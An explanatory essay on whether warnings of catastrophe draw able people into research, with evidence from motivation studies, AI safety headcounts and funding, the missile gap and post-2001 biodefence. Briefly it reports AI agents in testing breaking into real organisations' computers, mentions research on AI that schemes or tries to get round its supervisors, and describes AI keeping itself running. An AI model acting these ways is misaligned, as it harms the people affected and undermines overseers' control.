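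People who expected our way of life to end were slightly less likely to agree with the statement about enjoying life now, which is the closest to "eat, drink and be merry", and slightly more likely to say that we need to transform the way we live. Since 52% and 79% add up to 131%, at least 31% of them must have agreed with both looking after their own and changing the world. Wanting to protect one's family does not seem to rule out wanting to solve the problem.

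The survey does give Pinker some support. People who thought humans would probably be wiped out were more inclined to look after their own (60% against 44%) and to enjoy life without worrying (38% against 32%). But they were almost as likely as others to favour transforming the way we live (77% against 78%). Many people, though, would agree that we need to change without intending to do anything themselves.

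A more recent study, *End of world beliefs are common*, distinguishes beliefs about the end of the world by how soon people expect it, what they think will cause it, whether they think anyone can avoid it and what they expect to follow. The psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues surveyed more than 3,400 people in the United States and Canada, according to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*. Billet told the German broadcaster DW that people can tolerate threats that distress others if they think their actions matter and expect a utopia afterwards. The belief that their actions matter is similar to efficacy, although some of the people he describes may expect to act through prayer.

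Neither survey can establish how a warning affects people who hear it, and both cover the general public. If efficacy determines how people respond, specialists who know how to work on the problem should be the least likely to give up, though they may also know better than anyone how hard it is.

### Does purpose attract able people?

A warning of catastrophe can attract people both because it frightens them and because they want to do important work. Economists have studied the desire for important work separately from fear, often in ordinary labour markets.

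In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern collected job offers made to biologists who were finishing postdoctoral posts. Many had offers from several employers, some of which let researchers choose and publish their own work. Stern compared the offers each person received and found that employers that allowed this freedom offered salaries roughly 25% lower.

Comparing different people would have hidden this discount, because more able scientists tend to get offers with both higher pay and more freedom. Stern's method holds a person's ability constant, so it does not show whether freedom attracts the most able scientists. The sample was small, and the offers were not randomly assigned. But the subjects were trained researchers making real career choices, so the study is much closer to elite science than a survey about trees.

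The biologists gave up money for freedom and the chance to publish, not to prevent a catastrophe. The result fits the model in which people accept lower salaries for work that has a purpose, but it also fits the view that the best way to attract scientists is to let them follow their curiosity. An urgent programme that kept its results secret and told people what to work on would remove the freedom and the chance to publish that the lower-paying employers offered.

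In *What Motivates Innovative Entrepreneurs?* (2020), Jorge Guzman, Jean Joohyun Oh and Ananya Sen report three linked field experiments around an international competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They sent entrepreneurs messages that stressed either money or social impact and observed who responded. Women and people in more altruistic cultures responded more to social impact, while men and people in less altruistic cultures responded more to money. These differences did not seem to come from the kinds of company the entrepreneurs ran.

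This experiment studied innovators and measured what they did rather than what they said. But responding to an email about a prize is a small commitment, and the responses do not show whether the message attracted the most inventive people. The experiment does suggest that there may be no single answer to whether purpose attracts talent. A warning that emphasised how many people a researcher could protect might attract different people from one that emphasised how much money the field was about to receive.

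In *More Than Public Service* (2018), Elizabeth Linos sent residents of Chattanooga, Tennessee, postcards inviting them to apply to the police force, with the wording chosen at random. Postcards about serving the community did not attract additional applicants. Those that stressed either the challenge of the job or a long-term career made people about three times as likely to apply as the control group, with no visible loss in applicant quality.

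One likely reason is that people already knew the police serve the public, so a postcard with that message gave them no new information. They may not have thought of policing as a difficult, interesting job. Similarly, a student who has read for years that AI might kill everyone may learn more from hearing that the field has hard technical problems and decent jobs. A warning about a danger nobody has heard of would be new information, so Linos's result is much weaker evidence about the effect of such a warning.

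The Zambian experiment with health workers is the best evidence on ability, because Ashraf and colleagues had both applicants' school examination results and records of their later work. Linos checked the quality of applicants, Stern held ability constant but did not examine whom freedom attracted, and Guzman, Oh and Sen mainly measured interest. In both experiments that compared an appeal to service with an appeal to careers and also looked at quality, the appeal to careers did better.

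Both experiments involved jobs that already had a salary, a uniform or a training course. Many fields that protect people from disaster have none of these when the first warning appears. Promising careers in such a field would be misleading, so people who raise an early alarm may have to appeal to people's sense of purpose until somebody pays for jobs.

### High stakes and mistakes

A person who joins because the stakes are high still has to work well under pressure. In *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (2009), Dan Ariely, Uri Gneezy and colleagues studied how people perform when a lot of money depends on a few minutes' work. They asked 87 people in rural India to play six games that tested creativity, memory or physical skill. Each person could win a small, moderate or very large amount. The most a person could win was about what a typical person in the area spent in five months.

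People playing for the moderate amount did about as well as those playing for the small one. Those playing for the very large amount probably cared a great deal, because it was enough to make a big difference to their year, but they did worse. They earned about a fifth of the available prize, compared with more than a third in the other groups.

A second experiment used about two dozen students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who more closely resemble future researchers. A large reward improved their performance at pressing keys quickly, but worsened it at searching a grid for numbers that added up to ten. In a third experiment, students solved fewer anagrams when others were watching. Pressure seems to improve performance on tasks that need only effort, but not on tasks that require thinking, where it seems to do harm.

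Research needs thought, but it seldom depends on a single attempt lasting a few minutes. A scientist who panics can check her work the next day, and a colleague may find the mistake. The experiments are most relevant when someone has one chance to get something right, such as deciding during an outbreak whether to stop a trial. The pressure in the experiments also came from a personal reward, whereas someone trying to save others may feel less self-conscious, or much more anxious.

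For *Creativity Under the Gun* (2002), Teresa Amabile, Constance Hadley and Steven Kramer collected more than 9,000 daily diary entries over months from 177 employees on 22 project teams in seven American companies. They looked through the entries for signs of creative thinking, such as coming up with an idea. People were about 45% less likely to think creatively on the days when they felt the greatest time pressure than on calmer days. They also seemed to think less creatively on the days that followed.

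People who felt they were "on a mission" were an exception. They believed their work was urgent and important, and could concentrate on one problem for much of the day without interruption. They could be creative even under severe pressure, but days like this were rare. More often, people under pressure felt they were on a treadmill, with meetings, interruptions and last-minute changes of plan that had little to do with the main problem.

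People who think alarm improves research could reasonably cite this exception, and the early work at Los Alamos might be an example. But the exception depended on concentration as well as belief in the mission. An alarm can give researchers that belief, but it can also bring journalists, committees and requests for weekly progress reports, which interrupt their work. If so, a laboratory director who wants the benefits of urgency would need to protect researchers' time as well as remind them of the danger.

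The diaries also can't show what caused what, because nobody randomly assigned deadlines or missions. A project that is going badly may leave people short of both time and ideas, and a good idea may make someone feel that the work is important. The employees worked on products for companies, which is closer to research than throwing darts for money is, but most of them were not elite scientists.

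### Time to fail

The study most relevant to elite researchers examines the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity that funds outstanding biomedical scientists. The institute supports people instead of projects and tolerates early failure. In the years studied, it appointed scientists for five years at a time. Grants from the National Institutes of Health usually require a more definite plan and are harder to renew if the plan fails.

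Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), compared 73 Hughes investigators with several hundred similarly accomplished scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied on government grants. They gave more weight to the scientists who most resembled the investigators, then compared how each group's output changed after the Hughes appointments. The programme appeared to raise the number of papers by 39% and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. The investigators also explored newer subjects and published more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work.

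This large difference, among the kind of people an alarm is supposed to attract, suggests that able scientists do more important work when they are allowed to fail for a while. However, the institute chose its investigators and may have recognised promise that their publication records did not yet show. It also gave them prestige and generous funding, so freedom to fail may explain only part of the difference. Azoulay and colleagues measured success by citations. As with the COVID-19 papers, citations don't necessarily show whether research removes a danger.

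Alarm could lead a government to be patient with researchers, for example by giving a hundred scientists ten years of secure funding. But frightened funders often want results soon, and a threat expected in three years leaves little time for early failures. Alarm could therefore improve or harm a field's work, depending on whether it leads to long commitments or short deadlines, even if the researchers are equally worried in both cases.

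### The experiment nobody has run

The experiments suggest that a warning is more likely to recruit people if it also gives them something they can do, and that an interesting job or a secure career may attract able people at least as well as an appeal to service. Once people are at work, the experiments give more reason to worry about interruptions and short deadlines than about people caring too much. The aims of recruiting people and helping them work well can conflict, because the message that best persuades a student to join may create an atmosphere in which she works badly for years.

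No experiment has randomly assigned talented researchers to read either an alarming or a plain description of the same problem, then tracked who entered the field and what they achieved. The closest work, a survey of machine-learning researchers' reactions to texts about the risks of AI, measured their opinions of the texts rather than their career choices. Nor have researchers told a randomly chosen group of people already working on a danger that it was more urgent than they had believed, then measured their results.

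It is hard to test whether alarm draws exceptionally talented students into a field, partly because the experiment would need so many students. Suppose that 2% of suitable students would enter a field after reading a plain description and 3% after an alarming one. An experimenter would need about 3,800 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. A large university network could recruit that many. But if only one student in a hundred has the exceptional talent that people hope alarm will attract, the experimenter would have to start with 760,000 students to find 3,800 of them for each group, and then wait a decade or more to see what they did.

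## Whether alarm about AI has brought researchers to AI safety

AI safety is small enough for one person to list most of its organisations. It has grown as warnings about AI have grown louder, but salaries, funding and the technology itself improved over the same years, so it is hard to tell what caused the growth.

### How many people work on it

By one count, AI safety had the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers in 2022. About 300 did technical research, and the others worked on policy, governance or advocacy. An update in September 2025 put the total at about 1,100, including roughly 600 in technical research. If both figures are right, the technical workforce doubled in three years, growing by about 26% a year. But the update's method gives higher estimates for earlier years, and a curve fitted to its figures since 2010 rises by only 21% a year.

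The person who made the count searched for organisations online, looked at their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. Staff at two of the organisations disputed their figures, one as too low and the other as too high. The Center for Human-Compatible AI is listed with 10 technical researchers, but one of its members put the number at about 18. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence is listed with 25 people, but a member thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the risks of very advanced AI. Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. The list omits many Chinese groups and anyone who works on safety at a place that doesn't advertise it.

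The largest gap may be inside the AI companies. The list includes about 105 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the journalist Parmy Olson (2026) counted roughly 373 people who focus on safety at those three companies and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column. Her figures would raise the total for the field to nearly 1,400. Both counts depend on what the companies disclose and on how the counter separates safety work from ordinary engineering.

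Published papers suggest much faster growth. Another team had a language model read the title and abstract of every paper accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences, and classify those about AI safety:

| Year | Safety papers | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
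| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (two conferences) | 999 | 8.3% |

Between 2022 and 2025 the number of safety papers rose more than 15-fold, while the number of technical workers in the headcount only doubled. The same people can hardly have become eight times as productive, so most of the new papers must come from people not in the headcount. The team's own check supports this. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose text the team retrieved, only 150 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with five of the nine papers from 2019.

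Some of the outsiders have probably changed what they study. Others may be doing much the same work as before and calling it safety, since the category includes subjects such as adversarial robustness (making a model resist inputs designed to fool it), which many people studied without thinking about catastrophe. The conference figures also leave out blog posts, company reports and rejected papers, where much safety research appears.

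### More applicants than jobs

MATS, a training programme, pairs aspiring safety researchers with experienced mentors. In September 2025 its co-director, Ryan Kidd (2025), wrote in *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes* that applications to MATS were rising by 70% a year and that those to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, were growing 4.7-fold a year. An application shows interest, but it takes only a few hours, and one keen student may apply to five programmes. The numbers also depend on advertising. MATS, for example, publicised its summer 2026 programme by sponsoring the podcast Cognitive Revolution, which interviewed Kidd in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*.

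According to MATS, that programme was to be the largest yet, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. If applications grew by 70% a year, they would increase almost fivefold in three years. If jobs only doubled in that time, as they did between 2022 and 2025, there would be about two and a half times as many applicants for each job. Kidd thinks that a shortage of founders, organisers and grantmakers limits the field's growth and has made its programmes and jobs highly selective. Greater alarm might then attract more applicants without adding many researchers, though it could still improve the field if employers can identify the best of the larger group.

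The people trying to enter AI safety are also mostly beginners. People who follow hiring in the field describe a strong supply of young technical researchers and a shortage of senior ones who could supervise them. The hydrogen bomb project had a similar difficulty, probably for similar reasons.

The MATS programme reports that 75% of the people who finished it before 2026 now work in AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), transparency or security. But it admitted people who already wanted such work, and some of them would have found it without the programme. The figure also doesn't measure how many of them came because of warnings about AI.

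### Warnings, ChatGPT and money

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and in May 2023 many prominent AI scientists signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Both events came too late to explain the field's early growth. Without the duplicate, the 2025 list contains 69 technical organisations and research groups. Of these, 39 date from before 2023, 26 of them from 2020 to 2022. Readers commenting on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* mention a similar rise in new work, from fewer than 20 forum posts and preprints in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022.

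The early entrants had heard earlier warnings, from writers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in a much smaller community. They also had a rich patron in Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that funds this work because it wants to prevent global catastrophes. Of the conference papers, 120 credit Open Philanthropy, while the next most frequently credited philanthropic fund appears in 10. So alarm probably did bring people into AI safety before 2023, but partly by persuading a funder, which then made it possible for researchers to earn a living in the field whether or not they were alarmed themselves.

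The timing of the growth in AI safety research after 2022 fits several explanations. The share of conference papers on AI safety nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, just after ChatGPT became famous and scientists issued their most public warnings. By then, researchers also had capable language models to experiment on, so problems that had been mostly theoretical became tractable in Hamming's sense.

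The subjects they chose suggest that they were drawn to tractable problems. The largest category, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers, is interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model. Another 457 are about training models to behave as intended. Only 34 are about AI systems that scheme or deceive, and nine are about control, which means using an AI system safely even if it is trying to get round its supervisors. Those two subjects are the closest to what the public warnings describe. However, a researcher who fears a scheming AI may well decide that interpretability is the best response, and control research often appears outside conferences. The figures are therefore better evidence of which problems newcomers could publish on than of why they came.

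Salaries make motives even harder to identify. Kidd collected pay figures from the tax filings of American nonprofits in AI safety and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the available money and time. In 2023 the most common figure was about $178,000. Nonprofits only have to declare the pay of their senior and best-paid staff, so ordinary employees may earn less, though Kidd doubts that this affects the yearly medians much. AI companies can pay more, but talented graduates no longer have to make a great financial sacrifice to work on safety, so their presence in the field doesn't prove their devotion.

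Concern about safety can also affect where people choose to work. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic had benefited most from researchers' worries about reckless companies, and that Jan Leike, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, was not the first leader there to move to Anthropic. This is good evidence that some able people act on their fears. But Leike already worked on safety, so his move did not increase the number of safety researchers.

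### What entrants say about themselves

One way to separate these causes is to ask people why they came, as Coefficient Giving did in 2020 and 2023. According to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, the respondents included employees of AI companies, staff at important safety organisations and promising people early in their careers. Their answers to an open-ended question about the four most important influences on their careers included "my partner" and "inherent curiosity".

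The open question was sensible, because a list of options that included "fear of extinction" might have reminded people of a motive they had barely felt. But the funder ran the surveys partly to find out whether its grants had worked. Eli Rose, who reported the 2020 results, writes that the team concentrated on people it thought had probably been influenced by something fairly recently. That is a sensible way to learn which current programmes are useful, but it would exaggerate the influence of programmes on the field as a whole. The public report also gave only the ten highest scorers on each measure.

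People may also credit only the later steps that led them to their jobs. Suppose a student reads a frightening article, joins a reading group because of it, meets a mentor there and gets a job through the mentor. Years later she might name the group, the mentor and the job offer, but forget the article. The foundation's staff conclude from the surveys and many conversations that training and outreach have had large effects. They may be right, but that wouldn't make the frightening article unnecessary, since this student would never have joined the group without it.

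A survey that asked 70 people what had convinced them about the risks of AI would be more relevant, but its organisers offered to share the results only privately. The offer appears under *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, which compares several older surveys. One, from early 2021, asked people interested in AI safety what would help them. An organiser estimated that about half of the respondents came from the audience of Robert Miles, who makes popular videos on the subject, so by then public explanations of the danger were reaching people who considered working on it. Respondents in industry mostly wanted jobs, internships and fellowships, while academics were more interested in reading lists and suggestions for research problems.

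These answers fit the fear-appeal experiments, in which messages worked better when they also showed people what they could do. But a survey of people who are already interested can't show how many others would become interested after hearing a warning for the first time.

### How AI researchers react to the arguments

In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns tested several introductions to AI safety on 28 machine-learning researchers, chosen at random from those who had published papers at leading conferences. The researchers rated how much they liked each introduction, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

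In one pilot study, machine-learning researchers preferred technical pieces by others in their field. Their favourite was a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, who runs a machine-learning research group. They gave the lowest ratings to essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith that many effective altruists admire. In written comments, some disliked philosophical arguments, or an emphasis on existential risk and fear, and asked for evidence from real systems. People who think alarm repels the researchers it is meant to attract can reasonably cite these results, although the study was only a pilot.

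But the ratings measured how much readers liked each text, which doesn't show whether any of them would join the field. Critics of the pilot pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about human extinction. One guessed that a typical researcher would enjoy them and carry on as before. An article that didn't discuss AI risk at all could in principle have received the highest ratings. The texts also differed in content as well as tone, so the ratings can't show whether readers would have liked Carlsmith's argument better in calmer prose.

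The writers' reputations may also have affected the ratings. A machine-learning researcher may find the same speculation thoughtful from a respected colleague and silly from a stranger. The survey could have tested this, as one critic suggested, by giving different readers the same texts under different names. Gates, who was not an AI researcher, accepted that reputation probably mattered but noted that Gates's own talk had been rated close to the top. That talk was about existential risk throughout, so the subject alone can't have put everyone off. But respondents may have rated the talk generously because Gates was running the survey and had not yet paid them.

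A later survey, Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), came closer to an experiment. It randomly assigned one of four short readings to each of 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Three of the readings were warnings: a summary of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's essay on dangerous technologies, and a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article on AI that did not mention extinction.

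People worried slightly more about catastrophic risk after reading, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. The four readings had similar effects, though readers found Russell's the most convincing. One reader complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events."

The survey was too small to settle much. Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, or about 22 for each text. A simple comparison of two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.85 standard deviations, roughly three times the average effect in the fear-appeal experiments. Field asked the same questions before and after the reading, which makes smaller effects somewhat easier to detect, but the survey could still have missed a warning's effect if it was of ordinary size.

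The answers people gave before the reading are more informative. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. In another survey, AI researchers answered an open question about the one thing that worried them most about AI, and only 3% named existential risk. Many researchers seem to think somebody should take the danger seriously, but not to put it first themselves, and such researchers are unlikely to give up a good research programme.

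Most of Field's respondents knew little about safety research. Only 21% felt they knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to use some of the same means, such as keeping themselves running. The people least familiar with such ideas were also the least worried. Field suggests that scepticism may come from ignorance of the literature, but people who think a danger absurd also have little reason to read about it. The sample included about ten safety researchers, who know the terms and worry most, so they would account for some of the correlation. Only a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, so all the percentages may be quite inaccurate.

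### Whether the ablest are listening

The critics mainly doubt the quality of recruits, and there is a little evidence on this. Gates had also interviewed nearly a hundred AI researchers about the risks, only 39% of whom had heard of AI alignment at the time. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that those who thought the arguments invalid had, on average, a lower h-index, a measure based on how often a researcher's papers are cited.

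This is a little surprising, because the h-index rises with age and other surveys found that junior researchers were more worried. Ability and youth may both make people receptive, or one of the results may be an accident of a small sample. People can also express sympathy in an interview without acting on it, so Gates wrote to the researchers five or six months later to ask whether the interview had caused them to do anything new in their work. Nearly all replied. There was a faint sign that the interview was more likely to have a lasting effect on people who were new to the subject, but the researchers were reporting on themselves to the person who had tried to interest them in it.

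For *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* (2022), Nathan and Hyams interviewed 15 researchers, about half in AI and half in biotechnology. More than a third were leaders in their fields. The motive they mentioned most was curiosity. One AI researcher said that people like him don't care much about applications and want to know what thinking is. Another, a senior researcher, wished he didn't have to think about governing AI, because he found the subject "boring and distressing".

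Such a person may fully accept a warning and still avoid the work it calls for. He might be easier to recruit with an interesting technical problem that happens to matter for safety, and interpretability has perhaps become one. The interviewees also talked a lot about money. Several said that technical work paid best, so the best problem-solvers did that instead of policy. One described people with technical skills leaving Washington for higher salaries in California.

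Nathan and Hyams noticed that their interviewees tended to describe themselves as exceptions, saying that they had views on the dangers of technology but their colleagues did not. Perhaps the study attracted unusually thoughtful people. Or perhaps many scientists worry in private and each believes that the others don't, which a public alarm could change. The two explanations have opposite implications for a campaigner, and 15 interviews aren't enough to choose between them.

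### The summer of 2026

Some of those interviewees thought that scientific culture would change quickly after a prominent disaster, as it had after 9/11 or COVID-19. In the summer of 2026, news emerged that AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into the computers of real organisations. The break-ins were not a catastrophe, but they gave sceptics who had asked for evidence from real systems some to examine. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies then signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", and Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy.

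If all the signatories had worked at the four companies in Olson's count, they would have made up about a tenth of the staff. That is a lot of people to take a public position on their employers' business, and their signatures may have shown worried employees how many others agreed. But signing is closer to sharing a post than to changing jobs, and in the large climate experiment the message that most increased sharing did not get people to do more work. The signatories may also have been worried for years, and the incidents may only have made it easier to say so.

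The transfer of 150 engineers was large compared with the 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic in the 2025 headcount. The engineers already had jobs, salaries and managers, so they avoided the main obstacle facing applicants to MATS. However, they moved because a company decided they should, which is more like how boards responded to the year-2000 bug than like talented people following their consciences. Much of their work also falls outside safety research as defined here. Keeping a service running and protecting customers' data are worthwhile, but only some security work helps to stop an AI system from doing serious harm.

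So the incidents seem to have done something that years of forecasts had not, at least within one company that already presented itself as cautious. This doesn't show that they brought new people into research. Applications for the summer 2026 MATS programme closed in January, before the incidents became public. MATS has since closed applications for its winter 2027 programme, and the number it received would be a first indication. A 70% increase on the year before would not be evidence of an effect, since applications were already growing at that rate. Even a much larger increase could reflect the growing fame of AI, unless applications for jobs in capabilities research fell or grew more slowly.

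### Recruiting people when AI can do research

A beginner who joins the field in 2026 may need several years to become a good researcher, and AI systems will improve in the meantime. In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, one reader guessed that half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research. That reader would already put less effort into attracting beginners. Another replied that very little of these people's impact comes from their research, and that the cleverest recruits would use AI systems to improve themselves. Neither had data, but the value of using alarm to attract beginners depends partly on who is right.

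MATS distinguishes researchers who define new lines of work from those who develop existing ones through careful experiments. According to the Cognitive Revolution interview, employers have historically wanted the experimenters most, but this is starting to change as organisations grow and AI coding tools make the engineering easier. Kidd also said that the field's main strategy, judged by money and people, is to build AI systems that can speed up alignment research.

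Automating research could make recruiting another researcher more valuable or less. Suppose a project takes a researcher ten weeks: one to choose the question, eight to run experiments and one to check the result. If an AI system takes over the experiments at negligible cost, she can finish five projects in the time one took before. An extra researcher is then worth five times as much, provided that good questions don't run out. If the system also learns to choose questions and check results as well as she does, an extra researcher adds almost nothing.

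An August 2026 study by Anthropic compared automated researchers with ideas from 28 human researchers, which bears on whether people will continue to choose what to try. An idea that works in one experiment may not matter for safety in general, and independent researchers should repeat the work because Anthropic sells AI systems. Twenty-eight people are also too few to represent exceptional talent. If they were a random sample of researchers, there would be only about a 25% chance that even one belonged to the top 1%. The comparison therefore could not show that the best people had become unnecessary, even if the automated researchers did better. Any human lead might also disappear by the next model.

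Checking results may be harder to hand over to AI than other research work, because a safety researcher who lets an AI system judge its own work has to trust the system she is supposed to be testing. If so, the most valuable recruits in the next few years would be people who can already tell a sound result from a plausible mistake. These people tend to be established researchers with their own projects and students, like the physicists who turned Wheeler down in 1951.

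## When alarm draws talent into building the danger

The third view is that alarm draws people into building the thing they were warned about. For example, fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb led Rotblat and his colleagues to start work on one.

The argument has five steps:

1. The warning persuades some people that the technology is possible and important.
2. They conclude that somebody will build it whatever they do.
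3. They decide to build it themselves, because they think the likeliest alternative builder is worse.
4. They raise money and hire able people, partly by repeating the warning.
5. The danger arrives sooner, or in a worse form, than it would have without them.

Alarm can draw talent into building a danger only if the danger is something people create, unlike an asteroid. Even then, talented people may already know about the danger, or the people frightened by the warning may never get funding.

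Many people find the second step convincing. Clancy quotes a 1955 essay in which John von Neumann argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs", and that secrecy lasts perhaps half a decade. Clancy replies that several years may matter a lot if a dangerous technology is near. People who call a technology inevitable often mean only that someone will build it eventually, which is no reason to build it now.

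The third step can fail even if a builder is right to think herself safer than her rival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her rival is working alone and has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. She would have only a 10% chance, and if she enters the race she will win it half the time. That would lower the risk to 15%. But if competition makes both hurry and adds six percentage points to each one's risk, the overall risk is 21%, slightly higher than if she had stayed out. Her rival may also think he is the safer one, in which case her arrival gives him another reason to hurry.

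Guzey makes a looser version of this argument in *Why you shouldn't build your career around existential risk*. He believes that paying attention to something brings more of it into the world, even if you oppose it, and he admits that this idea is almost metaphysical for him. The five steps don't depend on anything metaphysical, but they do require evidence.

### The missile gap

Pinker claims that fear of a missile gap set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s. This seems to fit the argument well, because Americans who feared Soviet missiles built their own. The fear was certainly exaggerated. According to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), American intelligence agencies estimated in December 1957, soon after Sputnik, that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles ready to fire some time between mid-1960 and mid-1961. By February 1960 they expected 140 to 200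 launchers in mid-1961. In September 1961 they put the actual number at 10 to 25, and they later decided that even this was somewhat high. These figures imply that the 1960 forecast was at least five times too high.

The estimators could not see Soviet factories, or most of the places where the missiles might have been. They reasoned that a lack of evidence for missiles didn't show that there were none. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimates, wrote in a February 1961 note that the evidence on production was so fragmentary that his colleagues would have preferred to give no numbers. They circulated figures within the government anyway because they thought the Soviet missile was too grave a threat for them to stay silent.

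Satellite photographs helped to correct the error. According to the encyclopedia article *Missile gap*, the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and his deputy personally examined pictures from the Corona satellites in January 1961. Soviet launchers were large and should have been easy to see, but the pictures showed none. In February, McNamara said there was no evidence of a large Soviet effort to build these missiles.

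The order of events makes it hard to believe that the gap set off the build-up. President Eisenhower had given long-range missiles top priority in 1955, two years before the first alarming estimate, and work on the Polaris and Minuteman missiles was under way before John Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. Kennedy asked Congress for more of both in March 1961, after McNamara had seen the photographs. The United States kept deploying Minutemen until it had 1,000, years after the gap had disappeared from the estimates, so the gap can't have been the reason by then.

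Yet American officials were still afraid in September 1961. Even those who had been wrong about Soviet missile numbers that year could sincerely worry about 1965. The estimate issued that month, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), predicted 75 to 125 Soviet launchers by mid-1963 and said that Soviet leaders probably wanted several hundred. The US Air Force's intelligence chief dissented, estimating that the Soviets already had about 50 and would have 250 by mid-1963. The estimate also confirmed that the Soviet Union had some 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe.

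McNamara said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. This is good evidence that fear enlarged the build-up, though he was also defending his own decisions. Howard Stoertz, who wrote the CIA history, concluded that the estimates contributed to the missile-gap crisis but did not cause it, and his employer also had an interest in that conclusion. The evidence fits a weaker claim than Pinker's. Existing programmes grew larger and faster, partly because people feared a gap and partly because politicians and the Air Force found the gap useful.

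It's less clear whether alarm drew talented people into building the danger in this case. Building more missiles takes more engineers, but nobody seems to have established how many came because of the missile gap, or how able they were. People also disagree about whether these engineers added to the danger or reduced it. Someone who thinks that American missiles deterred a Soviet attack would say they reduced it.

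### Biodefence after the anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. The government gave most of the resulting research money to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) whose growth Clancy noticed. NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) gives the figures:

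| | 2001 | 2003 | 2005 (expected) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Biodefence budget | $42 million | $1,162 million | $1,658 million |
| Other budget | $1,999 million | $2,445 million | $2,646 million |
| Biodefence research grants | 95 | 491 | 887 |
| Other research grants | 3,242 | 3,478 | 3,280 |

The biodefence budget rose almost fortyfold in four years. Biodefence's share of research grants rose from about 3% to 21%, so a lot of scientists must have joined the field or relabelled their work. NIAID says general microbiology money paid for work on anthrax and plague before 2003, so some of the increase was relabelling.

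In March 2005, 758 microbiologists, including the Nobel laureate Sidney Altman and the bacteriologist Bonnie Bassler, objected in *An Open Letter to Elias Zerhouni* (2005), addressed to the director of NIH. They complained that NIH had prioritized work of "high biodefense, but low public health significance" (quoted in The Daily Princetonian's *Biologists criticize NIH focus*, 2005). They calculated that grants for studying the model microbes of basic biology had fallen by 41% (UCSF, 2005). They also claimed that money for research on bacteria that are rare or absent in the United States, such as anthrax, had increased fifteenfold (California Healthline, *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*). Another 77 scientists, who worked at NIH, soon made similar criticisms (Miller, *NIH scientists criticize agency*).

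NIAID replied that the signatories had compared grants over five years with grants over a period eight months shorter. If grants had continued at the same rate, that mistake alone would have produced an apparent fall of 13%. Correcting for it still leaves a fall of about 32%. But NIAID also pointed out that the signatories had looked at only four of the panels that reviewed such applications, while the number of panels rose from 21 to 30. Many of the missing grants may have gone through other panels.

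Both sides could be partly right, since basic work on harmless bacteria might have shrunk while the much larger category of "other research" held steady. NIAID's strongest argument is that the government had already decided to spend the new money on biodefence and would otherwise have given it to another body, such as the Department of Defense. If so, the alarm did not divert money from tuberculosis research. Spending on tuberculosis in fact doubled between 2000 and 2004.

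People are harder to replace than money, though. When asked whether researchers were leaving other fields, NIAID gave no count, but said that they would still be adding to knowledge of infectious disease and that the new field had created jobs for young scientists. In 2004 it approved 316 biodefence applications at a success rate of 25.9%, and 845 others at 23.5%, which implies that roughly 1,200 of about 4,800 applications, or a quarter, were for biodefence. A scientist had only a slightly better chance of a grant there than elsewhere, which suggests that the new money had attracted applicants until little advantage remained.

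None of them was trying to build a weapon. The worry is that scientists who develop vaccines and treatments need to handle the agents they are defending against, so a larger protective field gives more people the means to cause harm. There is no exact count of people with such access in 2001, because the government began security checks on them only after the attacks. By the end of the decade it had cleared more than 10,000. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of misusing that access in a given year (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of them would do so that year would be about 1%.

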